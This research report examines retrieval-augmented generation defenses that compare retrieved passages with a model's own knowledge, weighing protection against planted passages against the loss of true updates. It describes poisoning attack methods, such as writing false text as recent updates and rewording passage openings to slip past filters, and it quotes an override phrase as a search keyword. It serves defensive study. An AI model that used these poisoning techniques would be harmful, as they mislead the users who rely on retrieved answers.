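# What retrieval-augmented systems lose when they check retrieved text against what the model already knows

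## Retrieval, poisoned passages and what the model already knows

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection or the web before it answers a question. This gives the model access to facts missing from its training, but it also gives anyone who can add text to the collection a way to influence the answers. Security researchers have proposed many defenses against passages that attackers plant. One family of defenses compares each passage with what the model would have answered on its own, and removes, discounts or overrules text that conflicts. This step, called a prior check here, can stop a planted falsehood, but it can also discard a correct passage because it contradicts the model's outdated memory.

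Apple announced in April 2026 that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on September 1, and ABC News reported the handover when it happened in *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models, cannot have learned of the change in training because its training data ends in January 2026 (Anthropic, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*). Asked who heads Apple, it would probably answer Tim Cook if it had no retrieved text. If the system retrieves a news page that names Ternus as chief executive, the page is correct and the model's memory is out of date.

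Suppose instead that the page is forged and reports the appointment of a different senior Apple executive as chief executive on the same date. It conflicts with the model's memory just as the true page did. Both pages name a successor to Cook, who was still in office in the model's training data, and both date the change to a month that the data doesn't cover. Memory is some help against clumsy lies. For example, a story about a new chief executive in 2024 would conflict with two further years of news about Cook in the job. But memory is no help when the forger chooses a credible name and a recent date. Telling the true page from the forged one takes information that isn't in the model's memory, such as who published the page and whether independent pages agree.

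### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A retrieval-augmented system consists of a collection of texts, a retriever that searches it, and a language model that writes the answer. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, credit this design to Lewis and colleagues (2020) and describe it as the standard architecture for knowledge-intensive search and for many business deployments.

The retriever works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One encoder, *f*, turns the question *Q* into an embedding and another, *g*, does the same for every text *T* in the collection. The retriever then computes a similarity score for each text,

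score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where Sim is a measure such as the dot product, and keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, used *k* = 5 and a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts in their default setup. The score measures how closely a text resembles the question. Truth plays no part in it.

In the second step, the system puts the *k* passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model can then draw on both the text in the prompt and its prior, also called parametric knowledge, which is the answer it would give from its trained weights alone.

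A model's prior is limited by its knowledge cutoff, the point after which events are absent from its training data, though in practice the boundary is not sharp. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data (July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5) from an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable (January 2025). A cutoff can also fall between the announcement of an event and the event itself. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, which is after Apple announced Ternus's succession and four months before he took over. The model's training data may include the succession, but only as a plan.

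Developers add retrieval because what a model learned in training goes out of date and has gaps in specialist fields, and because models produce fluent but made-up answers when they lack knowledge. Retrieval is therefore useful mainly on questions where the model's knowledge is wrong or missing, and those are the questions where checking retrieved text against what the model already knows is least informative.

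A system that relied on everything it retrieved would make mistakes even without an attacker, because search results often include irrelevant pages. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, cite a count of the top ten Google results for each question in two standard test sets. The share of pages completely irrelevant to the answer was 34% for Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, and 50% for PopQA.

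### Planted passages

An attacker who wants a false answer from a RAG system only needs to get text into its collection, without touching the model. Zou and colleagues say an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news or running a website that a crawler will collect. For a company's private store, the attacker could be an employee. They cite an estimate, which they consider conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

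In the PoisonedRAG attack, the attacker picks a target question and a false answer, then writes passages that must rank among the retriever's top *k* results for that question and lead the language model to give the false answer when they are its context. The attacker can't see the collection or the model and, in the harder of two settings, knows nothing about the retriever either. In the running example, the question is who heads OpenAI, and the false answer is Tim Cook. The planted text is a short news item saying that Cook joined OpenAI as chief executive in a surprise leadership change in 2024. According to the same paper, GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023. A model with that cutoff had no knowledge of 2024 to check the story against, and a report of a real succession would have looked the same.

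Zou and colleagues tested 100 target questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one document) and MS-MARCO (which draws on web pages). They planted five passages per question among millions of genuine texts. In the harder setting, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively. Across all eight models tested, including GPT-4, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and the figures show how exposed RAG was then, with no defense in place.

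The attacker had an advantage because the system put five passages into the prompt and the attacker had planted five. The retriever fetched nearly all of them. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages in the prompt were false, so the prompt contained almost no genuine text to counter them. In a weaker variant, planted passages made up only about half of the passages in the prompt, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell to 69%.

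Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, again with five planted passages per question, but retrieved fifty passages instead of five. The attack succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS-MARCO. The share of correct answers fell from 76%, 74% and 82% respectively without an attack to 33%, 13% and 32%, even though planted passages made up at most a tenth of those retrieved. Zou and colleagues had reported 92% success against GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. The lower rate in the repetition may be partly due to retrieving more passages, but Munir and colleagues also used a smaller collection, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

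Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted only one passage per question and reported higher success rates than earlier attacks. They also found that without an attack, fewer than three of the top five retrieved passages were relevant to the answer for most of the 50 Natural Questions items they examined, so a false passage often competes with few relevant ones. Their planted text presents the true answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information. Genuine corrections also describe an old answer as outdated and a new one as current, so a defense cannot simply treat talk of an update as a sign of fraud.

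### When memory and passage disagree

Dai and colleagues sort RAG situations by whether the system's prior is right and whether the retrieved text is right, and they assign a proper response to each case. The examples in the table assume a model whose training data end in January 2026.

| Prior | Passage | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Who heads OpenAI? Prior: Sam Altman. Passage: Sam Altman. | Answer from both |
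| Right | False | Who heads OpenAI? Prior: Sam Altman. Passage: Tim Cook. | Keep to the prior |
| Wrong | True | Who heads Apple? Prior: Tim Cook. Passage: John Ternus. | Follow the passage |
| Wrong | False | Who heads Apple? Prior: Tim Cook. Passage: an invented successor. | Decline to answer |

Only someone who already knows the answer can fill in the first two columns. A working system can detect only whether the passage agrees with its prior, and in three of the four examples it doesn't. A system that follows the prior in every conflict is right when the passage is a lie about OpenAI but wrong in both Apple cases. One that always follows the passage is right about the true Ternus report but wrong on both forgeries. One that declines to answer whenever the two conflict never repeats a forgery, but it withholds two correct answers that it had available. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct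 answer either, because an old article that describes Cook as Apple's chief executive matches the outdated prior, and a system that trusts the match will be confidently wrong.

To test models on all four situations, Dai and colleagues built a set of 36,266 multiple-choice questions in which "I don't know" is one of the options. They separated two kinds of change that make a model's prior knowledge fail. In the first, a fact has acquired a new value, as when a prize goes to a new winner, so a true passage conflicts with the old value in the model's memory. In the second, the subject itself is new, so the model's memory contains nothing to check the passage against. For example, a model with data up to February 2023 has no information about the iPhone 16's processor.

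The instruction to decline is also hard to follow when the model has no knowledge of the subject. To create questions that a model ought to refuse, Dai and colleagues changed the answer in a true passage, so that the iPhone 16 had an A17 processor instead of an A18. Both versions are fluent and plausible to a model that has no knowledge of the phone. If it declines when the passage gives A17, it should, to be consistent, also decline when the passage gives A18, unless it looks for more evidence. Refusal is the right response when neither the model's knowledge nor the retrieved text is reliable, but the system needs some way to detect this.

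### How experiments count right and wrong answers

Most of the evidence on prior checks is reported as percentages of questions, and different papers can use the same word for different percentages. A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows the differences. In the attacked conditions, the attacker has planted passages for every question.

| Condition | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Neither |
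|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no retrieved text | 60 | – | 40 |
| Retrieval, no attack, no defense | 80 | – | 20 |
| Retrieval, no attack, with defense | 74 | – | 26 |
| Retrieval, attack, no defense | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Retrieval, attack, with defense | 65 | 10 | 25 |

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without retrieved text, here 60%, and it measures how good the model's prior knowledge is. Benign accuracy is the share that a defended system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it, here 74%. The same system reaches 80% with its defense switched off, so the defense lowers benign accuracy by six percentage points.

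When poisoned passages are present, the defense raises the share of correct answers (accuracy under attack) from 20% to 65%. It also lowers the attack success rate from 75% to 10%. This rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker chose.

These last two measures need not add up to 100. With the defense on, the system gives neither the true answer nor the attacker's on 25 of the attacked questions, because it declines or makes some other mistake. A system that refused every question would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless accuracy is also reported. Scoring also adds some error, because Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, even in a reply that mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate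 on Natural Questions was 92% instead of 97%. For PaLM 2, the two methods differed by one point.

A net change in benign accuracy can hide larger changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. With no attack and no defense, retrieval corrects 25 of its errors and spoils 5 of its correct answers, raising accuracy to 80%. If a defense then discards 8 of those corrections and restores 2 of the spoiled answers, accuracy falls to 74%. The net loss is six points, but the defense has removed about a third of retrieval's corrections.

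"Clean accuracy" is the term that most often misleads. Munir and colleagues use it for the share of correct answers in any condition, including under attack, though many readers will take it to mean accuracy without an attack. The 74% clean accuracy they report for their defense on Natural Questions was measured with poisoned passages in the system's collection. The comparable figure in the invented test is the defended system's 65% accuracy under attack, not its 74% benign accuracy.

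## How a check against prior knowledge works

Checks against prior knowledge differ most in how they handle retrieved text that conflicts with the model's memory. Some delete the conflicting passage before the model writes the final answer. Others keep it but give it less weight than text that agrees with memory. A system can also keep the passage until the last step and then answer from memory anyway.

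Whether a system deletes, discounts or overrules a passage matters when the passage is true. Once a system has deleted a correct report, no later step can recover it or use it to corroborate other reports of the same event. A discounted report can still determine the answer if enough other passages agree with it. A system that overrules a report at the last step still has the text and could show the reader both answers.

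To compare the designs, suppose a user asks in October 2026 who heads Apple, and the model's training data ends in January. The retriever returns ten passages. One is a news report of the handover from Tim Cook to John Ternus, and another is a product story that mentions "Apple chief executive John Ternus" in passing. Three older articles describe Cook as chief executive, and the other five passages are irrelevant. There is no attacker, and only the first two passages contain the correct answer.

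### Astute RAG

*ASTUTE RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to protect models from every kind of bad search result, including irrelevant pages, honest mistakes and planted text. The method takes a question and a set of retrieved passages and returns one answer.

1. The model writes a passage from memory that answers the question. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
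2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model groups the passages that agree, keeps conflicting ones in separate groups and leaves out irrelevant ones.
3. For each group, the model proposes an answer and a confidence score that reflects how credible the information is and how well it agrees. It then selects the best-supported answer.

The model can repeat the grouping several times. By default it groups once, in the same prompt as the final selection.

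The system treats the model's memory as one more document, and retrieved text can override it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. It answered Zachary Levi from memory, and one retrieved passage also supported Levi. Four others supported Jason Lee, the correct answer. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, because several sources supported Lee and its own memory conflicted with them.

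In the Apple example, by contrast, the count favors the outdated answer. The model writes that Tim Cook heads Apple rather than "I don't know", because nothing in its training data marks the fact as out of date. The grouping step may then drop the product story as irrelevant. Even if both passages about Ternus survive, they are outnumbered by a group of four, made up of the older articles and the model's own passage. A score that rewards agreement favors Cook, so the selection step rejects the true report. A capable model may notice that the news report is more recent and explains why the older articles disagree with it, but the prompts don't include an instruction to compare dates.

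There is only a rough estimate of how often Astute RAG picks the wrong side. Wang and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model, on 1,042 questions with ten Google results each. The model's answer from memory conflicted with its answer from retrieved text on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the retrieved answer was right 52.6% of the time and the answer from memory 47.4%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them, but that figure doesn't separate wrongly rejecting the retrieved answer from wrongly accepting it. Depending on how the errors were split, the method could have rejected anywhere from none to about 38% of the correct retrieved answers in these conflicts.

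In the same experiments, a language model judged the confidence scores accurate in 95.0% of cases, but it compared each score only with the text in the groups. A high score for Cook, supported by three articles and a memory passage, would pass. The "I don't know" option had some effect, since the model wrote an average of 0.69 memory passages per question when the limit was one. On roughly three questions in ten, it had no memory passage to compare with the retrieved text. Removing the labels that marked passages as memory or external lowered accuracy with Gemini 1.5 Pro only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%.

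Choosing a single group can also lose true text when none of the passages is false. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, compared Astute RAG with a plain system that puts all the passages into one prompt. They used questions with several valid answers, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan, who could be the basketball player or the professor. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% with the plain system and 15.0% with Astute RAG. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 7.4 points and Qwen2.5 72B only 1.4, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On a different set, in which some documents contained misinformation and each question had one right answer, Astute RAG raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 21.0% to 34.0%.

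### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter before a similar consolidation step. Passages written by one attacker for one question tend to resemble each other, so the filter splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes the tighter one, unless its passages share too little wording to look like variants of one text. The filter does not use the model's memory.

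Genuine passages can resemble each other too. With no planted text in the collection, the filter still removed between 12% and 33% of the passages, depending on the question set and the embedding model. Without the test for shared wording, it removed about half. If the search in the Apple example had returned three newspapers' versions of one agency report on the handover, the filter could have mistaken them for an attacker's variants and deleted the update before the system compared anything with the model's memory.

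The remaining passages go to a second stage, which calls the language model three times. In the first call, the model states what it knows about the question in under fifty words, or writes "I don't know". In the second, it receives that statement and the retrieved passages and must consolidate them. The prompt tells it to exclude text that looks like an instruction, text that gives a specific answer without context, and "irrelevant or conflicting documents", and to prioritize the most consistent information. In the third, it receives the question, the consolidated text and its own statement, and writes the answer.

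Astute RAG keeps conflicting passages in a separate group until the end, whereas TrustRAG's consolidation prompt instructs the model to exclude them. The memory statement and three older articles name Cook, so the two passages about Ternus are the ones that conflict, and the model is likely to delete both. If one of them remains, the model can still reject it in the final call. The prompt for that call warns that the external information may not be trustworthy and instructs the model to assess it, but doesn't warn that the model's own knowledge may be out of date.

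In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play in San Jose. A planted passage reports a surprising move to Levi's Stadium, while a genuine passage and the model's memory both give the SAP Center. In the deletion step, the model removed the planted passage, reasoning that Levi's Stadium is not the team's correct home. The outcome was right, but the model's reason assumed that the team had not moved. If the Sharks had really moved, a true report would have conflicted with the same memory and older passage, and the model could have removed it for the same reason.

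In another example, the system presented the model's own memory as outside evidence. The question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The filter had removed two planted passages and left three irrelevant ones, which the model then excluded. The consolidated information it wrote out was therefore just its own earlier statement that there were four seasons. The final prompt presented this text as external, and the model judged it trustworthy partly because it matched the model's own knowledge. Four is correct, but if the model's memory had been out of date, the system would have counted the same mistake twice, once as memory and once as external confirmation.

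### TRIS

The prior check in TRIS (Munir et al., September 2026) is more cautious about conflicts. It runs after two structural layers. The clustering layer re-embeds the retrieved passages with a second encoder, groups them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The overlap filter deletes any passage whose first twenty tokens (words or parts of words) match the question too closely. This filter catches the simpler form of the PoisonedRAG attack, in which each planted passage opens with the question so that the retriever ranks it highly.

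Neither layer uses the model's memory, but both can remove a true update. A help page headed "Who is the chief executive of Apple?" could be removed because it opens with the question, as a planted passage does. If older stories about Cook make up the largest cluster, the reports about Ternus may fall outside it. In one test on Natural Questions, the clustering layer removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages retrieved per question. Based on the averages that Munir and colleagues report, only about 2.5 of these were planted, so more than 14 were genuine, though many of those were probably irrelevant.

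The prior check is the third layer. The model first answers the question without any retrieved text. Then, for each passage separately, it summarizes what the passage claims about the question and judges whether that claim is compatible with its answer, contradictory or uncertain. The layer deletes a passage only if the contradiction is strong and the passage shows no evidence of a legitimate update. It keeps the passage if the model isn't confident, or if the call fails or returns something unreadable.

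Of the three designs, this one should be the least likely to reject the news report about Ternus, because the report describes a handover on a stated date, which is evidence of an update. The check could still reject it if the model summarizes it as "John Ternus heads Apple" and leaves out the date and the predecessor. The product story is more likely to be rejected. It calls Ternus chief executive without explaining how he got the job, which plainly contradicts the training of a model that learned Cook was chief executive. Many pages are like this after something changes, because their writers use the new fact without announcing it.

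Munir and colleagues chose to have the model judge each passage alone so that a lie can't override what the model knows just by appearing in five copies. This also prevents ten independent newspapers from jointly correcting an outdated memory, because the model treats them as ten separate contradictions. In Astute RAG, by contrast, four agreeing passages were enough to correct the mistake about Zachary Levi.

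An attacker can exploit the exception for updates by presenting false text as an update. The false story about the Sharks was written as a recent change, as were the passages that Zhang and colleagues planted. TRIS relies on the same model to decide whether an update is legitimate.

The rule about uncertainty helps keep true passages on subjects that are new to the model, and in a small test on recent events the check deleted no genuine passages. The question about Apple is harder because the model has an answer and no sign that it is out of date. In the default setup, however, many true passages never go through this check, because TRIS runs it only when the two structural layers disagree.

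### What the prior check added to TRIS

Munir and colleagues tested the layers separately and together on 100 questions from Natural Questions, again with GPT-3.5-turbo. They planted five passages per question and retrieved fifty. In the simple attack, each planted passage opens with the question. In the tuned attack, the attacker has access to the retriever and computes an opening that raises the passage's score. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination of layers.

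| Layers in use | Simple attack | Tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33.0% | 57.0% |
| Overlap filter | 4.0% | about 71% |
| Prior check | 68.0% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap filter | 3.0% | 53.0% |
| Clustering and prior check | 11.0% | 27.8% |
| Overlap filter and prior check | 3.0% | 68.0% |
| All three | 9.0% | 27.8% |

Against the simple attack, the two structural layers reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%, but adding the prior check raised it to 9.0%. Munir and colleagues attribute the rise to over-filtering, where the check sometimes deletes genuine passages because their phrasing differs from the model's prior. This is plausible, but in the ablation they recorded only attack success and running time for each combination, not how many genuine passages the check deleted.

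With 100 questions, a rise from three successful attacks to nine could also be chance. The two-proportion test that the researchers use elsewhere in the paper gives *p* ≈ 0.07. The rise on HotpotQA was larger, from 12% with the structural layers to 31% with all three, and is much harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ 0.001). The model judges passages one at a time, and a genuine HotpotQA passage often supplies only part of the answer.

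The prior check alone had no effect on the simple attack (68.0%, compared with 67.0% for no defense), but adding it to clustering lowered the rate from 33.0% to 11.0%. One possible reason is that many of the calls failed when the check ran alone. It took only 2.9 seconds per question with all fifty passages to judge, while the full system took 15.2 seconds with fewer passages left to judge. Unjudged passages are kept, so such failures would have left the planted ones in place. The 68.0% may therefore understate what a working check can do.

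The check was far more useful when the attacker reworded the question at the head of each planted passage. Rewording barely affected retrieval, with an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reaching the top fifty, but the overlap filter now removed only 0.01 passages per question. With the two structural layers alone, the attack succeeded on 32% of the Natural Questions items. Adding the prior check cut this to 15% and raised accuracy under attack from 43% to 61%. Chance alone would rarely produce changes this large (*p* ≈ 0.005 and 0.01). On HotpotQA, accuracy under attack rose from 34% to 45%.

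These results fit together once one looks at what reaches the check. Suppose that *p* planted and *g* relevant genuine passages get past the structural layers, and that the check deletes a share *b* of the planted ones and a share *a* of the genuine ones. The ratio of planted to genuine text in the prompt changes from

*p* / *g* to *p*(1 − *b*) / *g*(1 − *a*),

which is an improvement only if *b* is larger than *a*. How much the improvement is worth depends on *p*. In the reworded attack, about 2.5 planted passages per question got past the structural layers, and on HotpotQA the check cut that average from 2.55 to 1.22. It was removing about half of a large threat. In the simple attack, the overlap filter had already caught almost every planted passage. The check had little left to gain, and any genuine passage it deleted weakened the competition for the few planted ones that remained. A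 fallback in TRIS may have made this worse. If the layers together remove every passage, the system gives the model the original unfiltered set, with the planted text back in it.

The reversal also depended on the model's memory being reliable. Natural Questions dates from 2019, so few of its true answers could have been new to GPT-3.5-turbo, and a passage that strongly contradicted the model was more likely to be false. With questions like the one about Apple, the genuine passages are the ones that contradict memory, so *a* rises, and the same check could do harm even against reworded attacks. Memory is also a weak check when the false answer is plausible. Munir and colleagues describe a planted HotpotQA passage that imitated the style of the genuine Wikipedia text and changed only the name that answered the question. It got past all three layers, and they say this pattern accounts for most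 of the attacks that still succeed on that set.

A harsher test placed the planted passages at the top of the prompt, regardless of how retrieval ranked them. On 30 questions, the simple attack succeeded 10% of the time with or without the prior check. Against reworded openings, the check lowered the success rate from 57% to 40%, a difference of five questions, in the same direction as in the larger experiment.

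Munir and colleagues recommend using the two structural layers by default and adding the prior check only where those layers disagree. If the operator expects reworded passages, they recommend running the check on every question. An attacker who knows about the overlap filter has good reason to reword passages, since rewording barely lowers their rank. But an operator who runs the check on every question for this reason also runs it on questions that nobody is attacking, where *p* is zero and the check can delete only genuine passages.

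## How often a check rejects true text

Among the passages a prior check deletes, the share that are true depends on how common poisoned passages are and how much the model knows. Munir and colleagues did not measure false rejections in production, and they say the larger tests this requires are their most pressing follow-up.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often a check rejects true text. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its assumptions are crude.

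### A simple model of false rejection

Suppose a strict check deletes every retrieved passage that contradicts the prior. Let *p* now stand for the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, and *h* for closed-book accuracy. Assume that honest passages are true and answer the question, that poisoned passages always contradict the prior, and that the model always gives an answer from memory.

An honest passage then contradicts the prior whenever the prior is wrong, which happens on a share 1 − *h* of questions. The check deletes all the poisoned passages, a share *p* of the total, and honest passages amounting to (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*). The honest share of everything it deletes is

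(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) + *p*].

The table works this out for 10,000 retrieved passages.

| Poisoned share *p* | Closed-book accuracy *h* | Poisoned passages deleted | Honest passages deleted | Honest share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 | 990 | about 91% |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 7,920 | about 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 5,000 | 500 | about 9% |

The first and third rows describe the same model and the same check, which deletes one unpoisoned passage in ten, and differ only in the amount of poison. Security experiments often resemble the third row, because researchers plant several poisoned passages for each question. About nine in ten deletions in such an experiment would be correct, whereas about nine in ten would be mistakes in everyday use if poison made up 1% of retrieved text.

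Two of the assumptions exaggerate the problem. Irrelevant passages don't contradict what the model knows, so the check keeps them. If half of the honest passages were irrelevant, the first row's 91% would fall to 83%. Honest pages also contain errors, and deleting those errors does some good. The formula gives only an average over all deletions. The chance that a particular surprising claim is true depends partly on who makes it.

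### The break-even attack rate

A strict check also makes retrieval nearly pointless. Any text that passes the check either agrees with what the model already believes or is irrelevant, so the model gives the answer it would have given without retrieval. Its accuracy is *h*, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

The alternative is to trust everything. Let *R* be accuracy when all the retrieved text is honest, *q* the share of questions under attack, and *s* the attack success rate. On questions without an attack, accuracy is *R*. On attacked questions, the attacker turns a share *s* of the answers, leaving *R*(1 − *s*). Overall accuracy is

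(1 − *q*)*R* + *qR*(1 − *s*) = *R*(1 − *qs*).

The strict check is better only if *h* is larger than this, which means

*q* > (1 − *h*/*R*) / *s*.

With *R* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, the check helps a model with *h* = 0.4 overall only if attacks affect more than about 56% of questions. For a model with *h* = 0.72, the threshold is about 11%. The threshold is lower when the model does nearly as well from memory as it could with retrieval, so the check suits questions for which retrieval adds little.

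A success rate of 0.9 is realistic when planted passages fill the prompt, but an attack with a single planted passage succeeds less often. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) placed a poisoned passage at chosen ranks among the search results for RealTimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and used a DeepSeek model to write the answers. Accuracy was 75% without an attack or a defense. With ten results, the attack succeeded on 57% of questions when the poisoned passage came first and on 35% when it came last. With fifty results, it succeeded on 12% when the passage came last.

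Accuracy under attack was 38% when the poisoned passage came first of ten and 58% when it came last. Even if an attacker targeted every question, a strict check would help only if the model's closed-book accuracy was above 38% in the first case and above 58% in the second.

The formula also overstates the damage slightly. For the passage in first place, it predicts an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.43, or about 32%, but Chen and colleagues measured 38%. Some of the attacker's successes are presumably on questions the system would have answered wrongly anyway, so they don't lower accuracy.

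### Confident error and admitted ignorance

The published checks are less strict than this, partly because they let the model say that it doesn't know. Suppose the check leaves retrieved text alone whenever the model abstains, and let *w* be the share of questions that the model answers wrongly with confidence. It is right on *h* of the questions, wrong on *w* and abstains on the remaining 1 − *h* − *w*, where it relies on retrieval. Benign accuracy is then

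*h* + (1 − *h* − *w*)*R*.

With *h* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.8, this gives 0.80 for *w* = 0.1 and 0.56 for *w* = 0.4. Both models know the same amount, but the second guesses on more of the questions it can't answer. Compared with trusting all retrieved text, the check loses the answers that retrieval would have corrected, which are a share *wR* of the total. It gains the answers that retrieval would have made wrong, a share *h*(1 − *R*). The gain is 0.08 for both models, while the loss is 0.08 for the first and 0.32 for the second. All of the loss comes from questions that the model gets confidently wrong, rather than from those where it admits it doesn't know.

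Abstention changes the break-even rate too. Let *c* = *h*/(*h* + *w*) be the share of the model's committed answers that are right. The check pays when

*q* > (1 − *c*/*R*) / *s*,

which is the earlier formula with *c* in place of *h*. A model that knows little can still be a good basis for a check if it rarely answers when it is wrong.

Measured values of *w* vary widely between models with similar knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. OpenAI argues that standard tests encourage guessing because they count only correct answers, so a lucky guess earns credit and "I don't know" earns none.

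More recent models show the same spread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 questions from six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 was right on 57% and had a net score of 20, so it was wrong on about 37%. On the harder *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and 11% of its responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. These figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

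The table shows the results of the two formulas for these values, assuming *R* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9 for every model. The first two rows use SimpleQA and the others use AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Benign accuracy with check | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 64% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 25% | 77% |
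| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 62% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 88% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon know about the same share of answers, yet the check would lower GPT-5.5's accuracy by 18 points and raise Gemini 4 Carbon's by 8. The gain is probably overestimated, because the formula assumes that retrieval spoils a fifth of the answers the model knows. In practice, retrieval tends to work best on well-documented facts, which models also know. If retrieval never spoiled a known answer, then without an attack the check could only lower accuracy, by *w*(*R* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). The loss would be about 20 points for GPT-5.5, 8 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which leaves the models in the same order.

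Munir and colleagues' small test on recent events is a case of admitted ignorance. The check abstained on all ten questions and deleted none of the 50 genuine passages. This agrees with the formula, but a check that gave a confident wrong answer on a quarter of such questions would still make no mistakes on ten of them about 6% of the time.

Abstention makes the system easier to attack, because the check does nothing when the model gives no answer of its own. With *h* = 0.4, *w* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9, an attacker who targeted every question would succeed on 45% of them. The overconfident model with *w* = 0.4 would give the attacker's answer on only 18%, because it would keep its own wrong answers instead.

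### How common poisoning is in practice

All of these thresholds depend on *q*, and there seems to be no published measurement of it. The closest evidence concerns prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions to AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions, and many instructions across the wider study were meant to keep AI scrapers away. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 confirmed cases.

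If poisoned passages were equally rare among retrieved text, a strict check on a model with *h* = 0.9 would delete about 12,400 honest passages for each poisoned one. But planted facts could be more or less common than planted instructions. A keyword search can find an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions", while a false fact looks like any other sentence.

Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords that signal prompt injection and rejected 57% of the 27,860 matches, because text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contains the same phrases. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that false positives were also the main difficulty in early experiments with a similar search of the web. Checking retrieved text against a model's memory has the same problem with a much vaguer signal, because honest pages contradict that memory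 far more often than they contain instructions to a chatbot.

A web-wide average is also a poor guide to any one system, because attackers write pages to rank highly for particular questions. A company's private document store may have no outside contributors, while a shopping assistant may retrieve reviews from sellers with a reason to lie.

### Which questions attackers choose

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-documented attempt to influence chatbots with false text. Sadeghi and Blachez, who worked for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025).

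Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized that figure because NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts, had used obscure ones, and had counted some answers that flagged the claims as false. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site disputed the claim or called it unverified.

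Neither percentage estimates *q*, because both groups asked only about claims that the network had promoted. The percentages also aren't values of *s* for an undefended system, because the chatbots had whatever safeguards their developers had built in. Almost all of the 34 citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics with little reliable coverage. A model is unlikely to know much about these topics either.

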